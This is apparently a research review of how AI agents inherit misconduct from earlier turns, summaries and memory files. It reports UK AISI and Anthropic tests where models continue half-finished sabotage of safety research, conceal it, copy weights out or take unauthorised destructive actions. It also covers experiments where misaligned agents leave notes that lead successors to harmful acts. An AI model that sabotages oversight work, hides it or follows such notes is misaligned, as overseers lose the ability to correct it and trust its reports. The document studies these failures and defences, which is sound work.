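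That result needs careful interpretation, because a model that copies nonsense fails to use its trading tools and gets a high drift score without favouring either goal. Most of the correlations with the original results were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Still, copying would explain why their models coped better with pressure alone than with a change of goal. An agent that repeats its early good decisions stays on target under pressure, but continues to pursue the old goal after the goal changes. In the Bayesian model of many-shot prompts, each earlier trade would count as further evidence about which goal the assistant is pursuing.

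Reasoning often seems to interrupt the copying. The reasoning models resisted drift better in the first takeover, and Claude did better with reasoning than without it in the reversal test. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) similarly found that models made more errors in long calculations after seeing their own earlier errors, but that Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In the trading fund, though, Claude did not recover after the goal-switching takeovers even with reasoning. The system prompt told every agent to reason aloud before deciding, so even the non-reasoning versions wrote out some of their thinking.

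### Assigned goals and trained values

Menon and colleagues repeated the tests in a simulated hospital emergency room, with five seeds per experiment. The agent arranged patients in a queue and was instructed to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, whatever their medical condition. Messages about deaths and bad publicity pushed it to treat the sickest first. The drift score was the number of pairs in which an uninsured patient was ahead of an insured one, divided by the largest number possible. With two insured and two uninsured patients, the largest number is four, so one such pair gives a score of 0.25.

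The newer models recovered much better with the patient queue than with the trading fund. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure, only Qwen3 still showed notable drift. In the goal-switching version, only Qwen3 and the non-reasoning version of Gemini failed to recover fully. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The queue also partly corrects itself, since patients leave as doctors see them, while unwanted stocks stay until the agent sells them.

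To get a perfect score on this test, an agent must make an uninsured patient in critical condition wait behind an insured one with a minor complaint, so many people would prefer the agent that drifts. The trading test is less stark, but it also measures how closely an agent follows an instruction that has little to do with safety. Neither test shows whether a model would keep refusing harmful requests after taking over a conversation in which another model had agreed to them.

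*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group of researchers, suggests that trained values can be stronger than instructions. The researchers gave three programming agents a rule in the system prompt that favoured one value over another. The pairs were usefulness of data against privacy, convenience against security, and efficiency against security. Each agent completed 12 programming tasks in random order, ten times per condition. In some conditions, comments in the code argued against the rule, such as a colleague's warning that passwords in the code were a security risk.

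GPT-5-mini had resisted 30 steps of pressure in the trading fund, but when comments appealed to security, it went from never breaking the efficiency rule at first to breaking it in every run by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke rules without pressure but did so when comments appealed to privacy or, in the convenience test, to security. Both models largely kept to rules that protected privacy or security when comments argued against them. By contrast, Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes exported personal data without anonymising it after comments said that the full data would be more useful.

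For most of these agents, drifting meant writing safer code than their instructions asked for. This gives some reason to hope that inherited misconduct would influence a model less when it conflicts with a value that training has strongly instilled. But no agent in the study took over from another model. The comments also built up as the agents worked, so the study can't separate the comments' effect from that of the agents' own earlier violations.

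In two later studies, the earlier conduct was harmful. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) showed 17 models short accounts of an agent that had already taken three harmful actions, then asked them to choose its next action from two safe and two harmful options. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose a harmful option in 100 scenarios. When the system prompt told them to stay consistent with the earlier strategy, they chose a harmful option 91–98% of the time. The same instruction had little effect after a history of safe actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a harmful option in 76% of scenarios even without the instruction, although this fell to 47% when the options appeared in a different order. Reasoning was off wherever the provider allowed it, so these figures may overstate the problem for models that reason before choosing.

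In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out actions with real tools in 20 test scenarios. Across four model set-ups, the agents took prohibited actions in 0–5% of normal tasks and in 40–95% of tasks where they inherited unsafe work and an instruction to continue it. The rates for inherited work were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when a user asked directly for the same harmful result. Agents whose trained values lead them to refuse a direct request can therefore still cause the same harm when they inherit the work partly done, at least when someone tells them to continue.

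## Research agents placed in half-finished sabotage

AI companies use their own models as research agents, including for work on AI safety. An agent that secretly sabotaged that work could make later models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested four Claude models for this behaviour. It gave them research tasks to do from the beginning, to see whether they would sabotage the work unprompted. It also ran a continuation evaluation, in which they started partway through a task that an agent had already begun to sabotage.

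### How the test works

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which the tested model works inside a leading AI company. The scenarios vary in the research's purpose, its methods and whether its results would threaten the tested model's continued operation. In one kind of task, the tested model adjusts how independently a hypothetical future model will act. In the unprompted test, the model does the whole task without human help. Other language models then grade the transcript, and people review it for sabotage.

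In the continuation evaluation, a separate model writes a realistic trajectory (a record of an agent's reasoning and actions) in which the agent intends to sabotage the research and starts to do so. The testers cut the trajectory partway through and give the first part to the tested model as the history of its task. They then assess whether the model points out and corrects the earlier problems or actively continues the sabotage.

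Suppose a company asks an agent to label examples that will train a future model to accept being shut down. In the inherited history, the agent has reasoned that it doesn't want this training to work and has reversed some of the labels. The tested model takes over with half the examples unlabelled. It might reverse more labels, or it might repair the wrong ones and tell the company. It might also label the rest correctly and say nothing, which leaves the earlier damage in place. That response is neither active continuation nor correction, so if only 7% of runs actively continue the sabotage, the other 93% don't necessarily expose it.

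The position of the cut also affects what the model can still do. An early cut leaves it most of the work and many chances to do further damage, while a late one may leave little except the final report, where the main choice is whether to be honest about what happened.

UK AISI also compared what each model told the user with its private reasoning. In the labelling example, the two would not match if the model planned in its reasoning to reverse more labels but reported routine work to the user.

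### No spontaneous sabotage, but some continuation

None of the four models sabotaged research unprompted. Automated graders flagged some runs, but human reviewers attributed these to grader errors. Three models continued sabotage that was already under way. The table combines UK AISI's results with the separate mismatch figures in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

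| Model | Unprompted sabotage | Active continuation | Mismatch among continued cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | None found | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None found | 4% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None found | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, pre-release version | None found | 0% | No cases |

Earlier models often refused to help with safety research, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never did, so refusals don't explain their clean records in the unprompted test.

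UK AISI's summary gives the continuation rates without the number of runs, but the percentages imply a minimum. If they are simple proportions, a 5% mismatch rate for Opus 4.6 requires at least 19 continued cases, because one case in 18 would round to 6%. For 19 cases to make up about 3% of its runs, there must have been more than 500 runs. With that many for each model, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap between 7% and 3%. The result for Opus 4.7 would also be informative. If a model's true rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no cases in $n$ runs is

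$$(1-p)^n,$$

which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. No cases in 500 runs would therefore suggest a true rate below about 0.6%. This treats the runs as independent, and the uncertainty would be greater if many of them came from the same few scenarios.

The 65% figure applies only to cases in which the inherited history included reasoning about sabotage and the model then actively continued the sabotage. If mismatches were equally common after other histories, Mythos Preview would have continued sabotage covertly in about $0.07\times0.65$, or 4.6%, of all runs, compared with 0.15% for Opus 4.6. On this rough estimate, the two models differ by a factor of about 30 in covert continuation, but only a little over two in continuation of any kind. The exact ratio is unreliable because the Opus figure may be based on a single case.

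UK AISI doesn't know why Mythos Preview's reasoning and output so often didn't match. The model may have copied the secrecy as well as the sabotage, since an agent that plans sabotage in its reasoning will usually hide the plan from its user. But that doesn't by itself explain why the rates were much lower in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A low mismatch rate isn't necessarily reassuring, because a model that sabotaged the work without mentioning it in its reasoning would show no mismatch.

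Behaviour also differed between two checkpoints (versions saved during development) of the same model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that the earlier one continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%. Development can evidently change this behaviour quickly, though the cause of the difference isn't clear from these two figures.

### An earlier test of a single step

Jordan Taylor, a researcher at UK AISI, had already built a simpler test that asks for only one further step. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that the test is based on the idea that a well-aligned model should return to good behaviour whenever it finds itself in the middle of serious misconduct, whatever came before. This would also provide a second line of defence, because a mostly reliable model that slipped once could notice the slip on the next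 step and stop.

In principle, a hostile model should find the test hard to game. To pass every time while still pursuing its own aims elsewhere, it would have to distinguish inserted misconduct from misconduct it had begun itself, reliably report the inserted kind, and never accidentally reveal its own. But a model that is good at recognising inserted turns can already do the first of these.

The test uses 500 synthetic transcripts of agents engaged in misconduct, such as copying a model's weights out of a company, sabotaging research or accessing data without permission. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked whether they looked realistic. This process repeated until each transcript passed a set threshold. The transcripts also have labels on the messages that contain evidence of misconduct.

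For each transcript, the testers picked one of the marked messages at random from the last quarter and cut the text just before it, where the original agent was about to misbehave again. The tested model received everything before the cut as its own history, along with the original agent's tools, and wrote the next response.

Sonnet 4 then graded the new response on whether it continued the misconduct and, separately, on whether it openly acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong. A model passed the first test but failed the second if it ignored the misconduct and worked only on the user's legitimate task, or if it refused to continue without explaining what was wrong. The grader had instructions not to penalise the model for anything in the inherited transcript.

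GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 76%, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in about 58%. At least among Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, release date predicted the result better than size did. Wang and colleagues suggest that Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger Sonnet 4.5 because its safety training was more recent.

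Models were much less likely to admit that anything had gone wrong than to stop the misconduct. Claude Opus 4.5 admitted it most often, in about 48% of cases, followed by Haiku 4.5 with about 38% and Sonnet 4.5 with about 17%. Most models were below 10%. Haiku did not continue the misconduct in 92% of cases, so in at least 54% it neither continued the misconduct nor mentioned it. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the agent's work, because the earlier damage remains and they haven't been told about it.

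Testing only a single step may understate how often models would eventually report the sabotage. An agent might reasonably inspect the damage first and report it at the end, but this test would record no admission. The test may also miss sabotage that a model resumes later. The results are hard to compare directly with UK AISI's continuation rates, which also come from different histories and a different set of models.

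Wang and colleagues list several possible reasons why newer models do better. The models may have a stronger tendency to return to good behaviour, which is what the test is meant to measure. They may be better at recognising misconduct, although this can't explain everything, since small new models sometimes beat larger old ones. They may also be better at recognising tests or text they didn't write. In that case, the scores could rise without any improvement in how a model would treat misconduct it had begun itself.

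### Other continuation results and newer models

Anthropic had seen a similar problem in Claude Opus 4, released in 2025. Wang and colleagues report that once this model believed it had begun copying itself out of the company, it generally continued. Anthropic interpreted this as excessive deference to the user, with the model treating a past instance of itself as the user. The model's ordinary training had done little to penalise the behaviour.

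Mythos Preview's higher continuation rate doesn't extend to every kind of earlier misbehaviour. Anthropic also took records of real programming sessions in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or stopping running jobs. It cut each record just before the destructive action and had both models continue from there. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 on both models' records. The misbehaviour in these sessions usually came from overeagerness to finish a task, whereas UK AISI's trajectories contained deliberate sabotage. A model that is better than another at stopping overeager behaviour can apparently still be worse at stopping sabotage.

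This supports Anthropic's description of the sabotage result as a "fairly narrow weakness". The company was disappointed by the result but pointed out that Mythos Preview had improved at resisting inserted text meant to get help with weapons and similar misuse. Even a narrow weakness matters in research on controlling future models, which is one of the worst places to have one.

Anthropic's automated audits include a related measure for newer models. In these audits, one model investigates another in thousands of simulated sessions, and a judge model scores the behaviour. One score, full-turn prefill susceptibility, measures concerning behaviour after the investigator has inserted complete harmful turns in the tested model's voice. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1, the newest model in the comparison, was slightly more susceptible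 than Opus 5 but less so than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

The score covers many kinds of harm, so it doesn't show whether Mythos 5.1's rate of continuing research sabotage would be higher or lower than Mythos Preview's 7%. Some of the sessions inserted text into the model's private reasoning, which commercial users can't do. Anthropic acknowledges that the audit is weak on work involving several agents, because the investigator has to play all the others. It uses real sessions sparingly, partly because one model's transcripts differ from what a new model would normally encounter.

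Among the newer models, UK AISI tested Mythos 5 but didn't receive Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### What continuing sabotage means

In the most practical reading, continuation measures a risk in systems that use several models. UK AISI gives the example of a research environment in which one model inherits another's trajectory. If the earlier model has begun to sabotage the work, the company needs the next one to notice and correct it. The next model's reason for continuing the sabotage matters less here, because reversed labels damage a training run either way.

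Anthropic objects that such situations may not arise in real use, because some model would have to begin the sabotage, and the unprompted test found none that did. If $s$ is the share of tasks in which an agent begins sabotage and $q$ is the chance that its successor continues, the two happen together in a share

$$s\,q$$

of tasks. With an invented $s$ of one in 10,000 and a $q$ of 7%, that is seven tasks in a million. But the value of $s$ for these four models isn't the only one that matters. The agent that begins the sabotage could be an older model, a model from another company or one that an attacker has manipulated.

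A successor that does nothing worse than keep quiet can also let sabotage survive. Let $d$ be the chance that each new agent reports the earlier damage. If the agents act independently, the damage goes unreported through $k$ handoffs with probability

$$(1-d)^k.$$

If $d$ is 10%, roughly the upper end for most models in the single-step test, the damage has a 59% chance of going unreported through five handoffs. At Opus 4.5's rate of 48%, the chance is about 4%. Raising the reporting rate could therefore protect a company more than reducing active continuation from 7% to zero. There would be much less practical reason to worry if a company planted sabotage in its real multi-agent systems and found that the next agents almost always reported it.

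Continuation may reveal a hidden tendency to begin sabotage, which would be more alarming. UK AISI raises this possibility cautiously and calls the relationship unclear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the contrast between the two tests a "troubling pattern". The best argument for this reading is that unprompted tests cover few situations and could easily miss a model that sabotages very rarely or waits until it is confident of escaping detection. Starting the model after the first bad act makes a rare state common enough to study. The high mismatch rate adds to the concern, because one would expect a model with its own sabotage goal to conceal what it is doing.

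But as with prefills, a model may continue something it would almost never begin. Results from the four Claude models can't show how the two tendencies are related, because all four scored zero on unprompted sabotage. Researchers could get better evidence by training some models to sabotage research secretly and others to behave well. If the secret saboteurs continued half-finished sabotage no more often than the others, the test would be a poor detector of hidden tendencies, and Opus 4.7's clean result would be weak evidence about whether it might begin sabotage elsewhere.

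The model may also just be playing a part, carrying out the plan that the assistant in the history had made. This fits earlier findings that an instruction to stay consistent can make normally careful models choose harmful actions. It could explain the concealment too, since a convincing saboteur wouldn't announce the sabotage in a progress report. On this view, the 7% reflects how strongly Mythos Preview keeps to an established character, and the model has no goal of undermining research.

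Testers could check this by presenting the same sabotage as another agent's work, for example in a shared folder, instead of as the model's own earlier turns. If the model were only keeping up its own character, the continuation rate should fall sharply. A similar rate in both versions would be evidence against role-play and suggest that the model was willing to advance the sabotage itself. Even if the model were role-playing, it could still do real damage in a real system if it had access to a company's code.

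Finally, the scenarios may be too artificial to show how models behave in real use. UK AISI found that all the models it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked. Its earlier *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) used a much more realistic software environment. The models could barely distinguish ordinary tasks in this environment from real deployment, but they could still recognise the sabotage scenarios. The study concluded that some of this recognition may be unavoidable, because the task itself reveals that it is a test. It found no clear sabotage in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 or GPT-5, but those results may not show how the models behave in real use either.

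Models commented on being tested less often in the continuation evaluation than in the unprompted one. The share of runs in which they raised the possibility fell from 12% to 2.2% for Mythos Preview and from 16% to 3.9% for Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 hardly ever mentioned it in either test. A model can recognise a test without writing that down, so these figures don't establish how often the models recognised one. When asked to tell real deployment data from ordinary tasks reproduced with the method that generated the continuation histories, Mythos Preview was right 74% of the time and Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time.

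The artificiality of the scenarios could also make the measured rate either too high or too low. A model that suspects a test might treat the scenario as fiction and play along, which would make 7% too high. It might instead behave especially well because it expects someone to read the transcript, which would make 7% too low and Opus 4.7's zero less reassuring. The objection that the scenarios are artificial would be much weaker if the rates stayed about the same in histories built from real agent sessions that models couldn't distinguish from ordinary work. In other experiments, Anthropic already suppresses some of the internal signals linked to recognising a test. Doing the same with half-finished sabotage could show whether suspicion changes what the models do next.

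## Handoffs through summaries and memory files

In UK AISI's continuation test, the models received the earlier agent's reasoning and actions in full. When an agent works for days, its context window fills up or its session ends, and the next instance usually starts from only a summary or a file of notes.

Compaction begins when the history $h$ takes up a set share $\alpha$ of the context window's length $L$:

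$$\ell(h)\ge\alpha L,$$

where $\ell(h)$ is the history's length in tokens. A summariser, often the same model, then writes a short account $C(h)$, and the agent's next output comes from $\pi(\cdot\mid C(h))$ instead of $\pi(\cdot\mid h)$. An agent's memory file can also reach later sessions on unrelated tasks.

### What summaries lose and what they add

Summaries focus on what an agent needs to continue, such as the goal, the progress so far and the next steps, and can easily omit limits on how it should do the work. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running GPT-OSS-120B to suggest emails to delete from an inbox, but not to act until the user told it to. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, when a scripted user message asked it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

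Only 25 of the 100 summaries included the user's limit. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions with the limit (8%) and in 28 of the 75 without it (37%). Losing the limit therefore accounts for most of the deletions, though the agent deleted no emails in most of the sessions where the limit was lost.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted limits and preferences into long histories and found that the compaction methods kept 17% of them on average. The test was partly artificial, since each chat history combined about 128 unrelated conversations. But no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 requirements from real software problem reports. On one set of agent histories, the best methods kept about 90% at 10,000 tokens, and less as the histories grew towards 100,000. Compacting earlier might therefore help, but the agent would then compact more often.

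Summaries can also contain permissions and restrictions that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave small open-weight models record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks, along with a hidden ledger of which actions were allowed, forbidden or subject to approval. On new test tasks, two AI readers found an unfounded restriction in 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4% of GPT-OSS-20B's, and an unfounded approval in 0.1% and 1.3% respectively. The true rates may be higher, because the readers saw only summaries that a simple program had flagged.

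Of the 42 false approvals, 18 could be traced to an approval that someone had later withdrawn, and 21 to a remark by someone with no authority to approve anything. In one case, a colleague approved the renaming of a folder and withdrew the approval two steps later, but the summary still listed it. The successor renamed the folder in two of four runs, but in none when Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler.

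Across two sets of such cases, removing the false approvals reduced the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120. Successors that received the full history took no unauthorised actions in 120 runs. Chu decided to combine the two sets only after seeing the results. In a later set, the reduction was smaller, from 17 to 11 out of 48 runs, and could have been chance. The reduction in the combined sets came entirely from GPT-OSS-20B. For that model at least, false approvals in summaries were rare but often led to unauthorised actions.

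Errors can build up in memory over several rounds. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), researchers repeatedly fed an agent's own action logs back into the history from which a model wrote its memory. The model created 171 permission records that cited only those logs, compared with 4 in a control. The main effect on the agent's behaviour was that it did things it was allowed to do less often. Its rate of legitimate actions was 14.3 percentage points lower than in the control, while its rate of unauthorised actions rose by less than three points.

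### Why a successor may follow the notes

One reason is where the summary appears. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) examined seven recorded Claude Code sessions. In all of them, the software put the summary where the user's request normally goes, with an instruction to continue "without asking the user any further questions". A summariser's guess therefore looks like something the user said, and the instruction discourages the agent from checking it.

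*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reports that the agent also can't tell which summary entries record real events and which are the summariser's inferences. The paper traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure, and in 29 of them that action carried out a specific summary entry. Successful runs presumably follow summary entries too, so the figure doesn't show that following a summary is usually a mistake, but it does show that a bad entry can lead directly to a bad action.

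Models sometimes write direct orders to their successors. According to Chu, OpenAI found compaction summaries from reinforcement learning that contained instructions to conceal failures and invent missing data. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and says better grading in training lowered the rate in later runs. In a separate case, a successor obeyed restrictions that its predecessor had made up.

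A UK AISI hacking test in July 2026, in which agents took unauthorised action against real people, may be another example of summaries misleading an agent. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, cite it as a case of misaligned goals that persisted through compaction. UK AISI's *Incident Report* offers little support for that reading, since it does not mention summaries and attributes the behaviour to the agent's persistence, a hard and sometimes misconfigured task, open internet access, weak monitoring and a lack of explicit limits. According to Pignati (2026), in *Not an Isolated Case*, the accompanying technical report warns that compaction can turn an agent's suspicion that a person is real into false certainty that the person is part of a simulation. But compaction is not among the five contributing factors that Pignati lists from that report.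 The incident therefore illustrates how a summary might erase a doubt, but it does not show that the agents would have behaved better with their full history.

### A misaligned agent's note to its successor

The errors in Chu's summaries were accidental. Das and colleagues tested whether an agent with a misaligned goal would use memory to pass that goal on. They built 20 scenarios in 17 simulated environments, including a bank's fraud desk and a software project, and tested 11 models.

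Each run had two sessions. In the first, a system prompt made the agent misaligned, but it lacked the tool, permission or opportunity to act on its goal. It also had a memory tool, which the researchers described only as a way to append a note that would survive resets. In the second session, an agent with a neutral system prompt and an unrelated task received the memory and was able to take the harmful action.

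In one scenario, the first agent wants to delete a project's wiki folder, which it regards as a security risk, but its task only allows it to read files. The second agent has to save code changes and has permission to delete files. The folder holds the team's only copy of its operating instructions, and the environment contains evidence of this. A run counted as a success for the misaligned goal if the first agent wrote the goal down and the second took the harmful action. A judge model assessed the note, and a fixed rule identified the action.

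The same model played both parts, with eight runs for each scenario. When the first system prompt spelled out the goal, the whole chain succeeded in 58% of runs. The rate ranged from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The averages exclude Claude Fable 5 because safety classifiers blocked most of its scenarios. These prompts could also suggest carrying the goal into later sessions, so the result mainly shows that memory can transmit a goal.

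A second type of prompt described only the agent's values and character, with no instruction to pursue the goal or write anything down. The chain still succeeded in 18% of runs, ranging from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini. In the control condition, where the first agent also had a neutral prompt, no successor took the harmful action.

When the first agent wrote the goal down, its successor usually acted on it. For each model, the first agent recorded the goal in at least one of eight runs in about 13 scenarios, and its successor acted on it in at least one run in about 12.5. In a separate analysis, successors attempted the harmful action in 72% of runs when the conditions suited it and in 32% when they did not, for example because the permission was still missing. The attempts that could not succeed suggest that these successors were following the note without much thought about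 its purpose.

For each model and scenario, the researchers ran an automated search for a system prompt that produced the behaviour, then measured how reliably that prompt did so. The 18% therefore does not estimate how often agents with such values would behave this way. The misalignment also came from a prompt, and a goal acquired in training might have different effects. Das and colleagues claim only that this kind of inheritance can happen.

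They also inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents, in ten combinations of model and scenario. Memory grew substantially in eight of these, and in five of the eight the successor still took the harmful action at close to the maximum rate after all 100 sessions. The effect faded in the three most harmful scenarios. In one, an agent in the eleventh session added a warning that the note was malicious. In another, the first agent to find the note tested it and flagged it as suspicious. In the third, the note gradually lost its influence as other notes accumulated. Each extra session gives another agent a chance to object, but these agents could only add to the memory, not delete the note.

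A model that rarely passes on a bad goal may still follow one from another model. In a scenario about destroying a colleague's branch of code, GPT-5.6 Sol destroyed the branch in two of eight runs when a misaligned copy of itself had played the first part, and in all eight when Gemini 3.6 Flash had. Das and colleagues found 12 combinations in which another model's notes had more effect than the successor's own. In most of these, the successor nearly always acted on the note when the researchers planted it, so the rate with its own notes was low because its earlier copy had failed to write the note. A test that used only one model would have missed how readily the successor acted on such notes.

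### When compaction breaks the thread

Losing context can also weaken the influence of earlier work. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied one coding session in which the model Qwen3.8-27B tried to remove unwanted line breaks from text copied out of Pi, a program for running coding agents. The agent had decided to intercept Pi's copy function, but the first compaction came before it had built anything. The researchers restarted the session from that point many times, varying how they compacted the history.

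Pi's default method has the model write a summary. A popular extension, pi-vcc, shortens the record by fixed rules. Woolford designed a third method, TC, which keeps all the user's messages and the agent's visible prose word for word. It also provides an explanation of what is missing and a tool for searching the full history, including the agent's earlier reasoning.

| Method | Runs that kept the earlier direction |
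|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| TC | 24 of 35 (69%) |
| TC without the explanation of what is missing | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| TC without access to earlier reasoning | 40 of 70 (57%) |
| Pi's default summary | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| pi-vcc | 12 of 35 (34%) |

With GPT-6.1 Terra, the agent kept the direction in 14 of 20 runs under TC without access to reasoning and in none of 20 under Pi's default summary. Blind scorers judged the results, and the researchers registered their main predictions in advance. But all the runs start from one decision in one session, so the rates could be very different for another task.

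Before compaction, the agent had considered whether it could reach the copy function and concluded that it could. In 26 of the 35 default summaries it wrote, Qwen flatly stated that the agent couldn't. Some agents then treated the summariser's error as their own finding, and one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no official way to intercept the function. Yet the summary's conclusion on this point had no clear link to whether a Qwen run kept its direction. A better predictor was whether the agent had the plan in mind when it reread the relevant code. Runs kept the direction 86% of the time when the agent had the plan in mind and 44% of the time when it didn't.

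In this session, losing the plan was a failure. If the plan had been to sabotage the work, the same loss would have been welcome. Suppose a direction survives each compaction independently with probability $r$. It then survives $k$ compactions with probability

$$r^k.$$

At the 37% rate of Pi's default summary, that is about 5% after three compactions, compared with 32% at TC's rate. Real misconduct could last much longer. The agent had stated its decision about the copy function only in its reasoning, which Pi's summariser doesn't see. But a bad goal that a summary lists as the current task would probably survive compaction.

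Forgetting is also a poor safeguard if it affects good and bad plans equally. Let $s$ be the share of handoffs that involve misconduct, $D$ the cost of continuing it and $c$ the cost of losing a good plan. If compaction lowers the chance of continuing either kind of plan by the same amount, the loss is worthwhile on average only when

$$sD>(1-s)c.$$

If one handoff in a thousand involves misconduct, leaving plans out of every handoff is worthwhile only if continuing the misconduct is about a thousand times as harmful as losing a good plan. That might be true of sabotaged safety research, but hardly of ordinary programming. Compaction may also remove the evidence a successor would need to notice and report the misconduct.

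### Remedies at the handoff

Labels can indicate how far a successor should trust what it reads. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* reports that Hermes, a program for running agents, adds a notice to every summary that the agent should treat it as "background reference, NOT as active instructions". A general notice may not be enough. Under Pi's default method, 31 of 35 agents showed they knew they were working from a second-hand account, but they still tended to accept its conclusion about the copy function.

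Agents kept their direction in 24 of 35 runs with TC's explanation of what was missing and in 20 of 35 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanation did change what they looked up. With it, 8 of 37 searches were about the design or earlier decisions, compared with none of 37 without it, and six of those eight recovered the original plan. A label is therefore more useful when the successor can also consult the original record.

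Labels on individual claims look more promising than a notice on the whole summary. Chu cites work by Zhan and colleagues in which labels recording the authority behind each memory sharply reduced unauthorised actions. A label that only named the author would help less with the notes in the experiment by Das and colleagues, because a trusted agent wrote them. The label would have to show whether the user had approved the action.

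Good evidence supports restating the user's limits at each handoff. In the inbox experiment, this reduced sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13 out of 100. Wang and colleagues also built a tool that extracts the limits, stores them separately and attaches them to every summary. The tool preserved more than 90% of the limits, and models then chose the compliant answer in 93.4–96.3% of multiple-choice tests. Asking the summariser to take special care with limits worked less well, preserving fewer than 40% of them in the chat histories.

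Restating the rules does not cancel a false statement in a summary. Chu planted a false approval in summaries, and successor models acted on it in 53 of 142 runs. Adding the correct permissions only reduced that to 42 runs, while removing the false approval reduced it to one. A handoff system should therefore remove false statements from the summary as well as add correct information.

Clearer rules can also keep errors out of the summary. Chu's original system prompt vaguely required approval for some actions. The new wording required it only for actions named in the rules or the user's request. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an unfounded restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents still asked for required approvals about as often as before. This works only if the written rules are complete, since an agent might skip an expected approval that nobody wrote down.

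Another proposal is to pass on facts but not plans, so that the successor must work out its own next step from the user's request. But harmful entries often look like facts. "The colleague approved the change" and "the copy function is out of reach" were both false factual claims. The method in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* instead checks each entry against the record of what happened and removes those without support. That should catch many false approvals, but an accurate account of a predecessor's sabotage plan would pass the check. Removing plans also has a drawback, as the agents that lost track of theirs in the copy-function case show. Directly comparing handoffs with and without plans would help settle whether the gain in safety outweighs that drawback.

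Developers can also screen notes before storing them. When Das and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 review each note and discard suspicious ones, the misaligned goal succeeded in 27% of runs, down from 58%. They suggest a second check, just before the successor acts, of whether its current task justifies the action. An agent saving code changes, for example, would need a reason from that task to delete the wiki. They did not test this check, but it has the advantage of not requiring anyone to know that the note is harmful.

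Starting afresh removes a bad note only if the successor can't find it elsewhere. When Das and colleagues took away the memory tool but kept the agent's files, the first agent wrote its goal to a file in 74% of sessions. The successor had to find and open that file, and the goal succeeded in 11% of runs, compared with 71% for the same combinations of model and scenario with memory. A fresh start therefore needs clean files as well as an empty memory. The new agent also needs the user's original request and limits, or it may repeat the mistake in the inbox.

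A fresh start makes the most sense when there is reason to suspect the previous agent. If that agent was reliable, keeping the full history is often better, as the copy-function case and Chu's false approvals suggest. But a full history also carries over any misconduct, and some models in UK AISI's sabotage test continued the misconduct they found there. A company that suspects sabotage could keep the old record for its investigators and give the next agent only the original request, any limits the user set, and files that someone has checked.

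## Whether models notice that earlier turns are not theirs

Role tags don't show which model wrote an earlier turn, but the wording might. Wang and colleagues, who reported the single-step test of half-finished misconduct, use "prefill awareness" to mean a model's ability to tell that someone else inserted or edited its earlier text. They tested how well models can do this, and whether models that notice are less likely to follow the text.

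### A test built on harmless preferences

A model that abandons a half-finished plan to steal data may have recognised that the plan was not its own, or it may just refuse to help with theft, whoever planned it. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues used about 1,500 questions with nothing at stake, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbuster games. They asked each question in seven wordings and, for each model, kept only the questions it answered the same way every time. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 such stable preferences. Seven other models also had enough stable preferences and accepted prefills.

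The researchers then inserted text in one of three places:

- In the reasoning, they inserted a train of thought that leaned towards one option and broke off mid-sentence. Where a company doesn't let outsiders write a model's hidden reasoning, they put imitation reasoning at the start of the visible answer.
- At the start of the answer, they inserted about 25 words in favour of one option, again broken off mid-sentence.
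- In a past turn, they inserted a complete earlier answer, followed by a user message asking for a final choice.

The insertions argued either for or against the model's usual preference. In the main experiment, the tested model had written the inserted text itself after being told which side to argue, so the wording was closer to its own than another model's would be.

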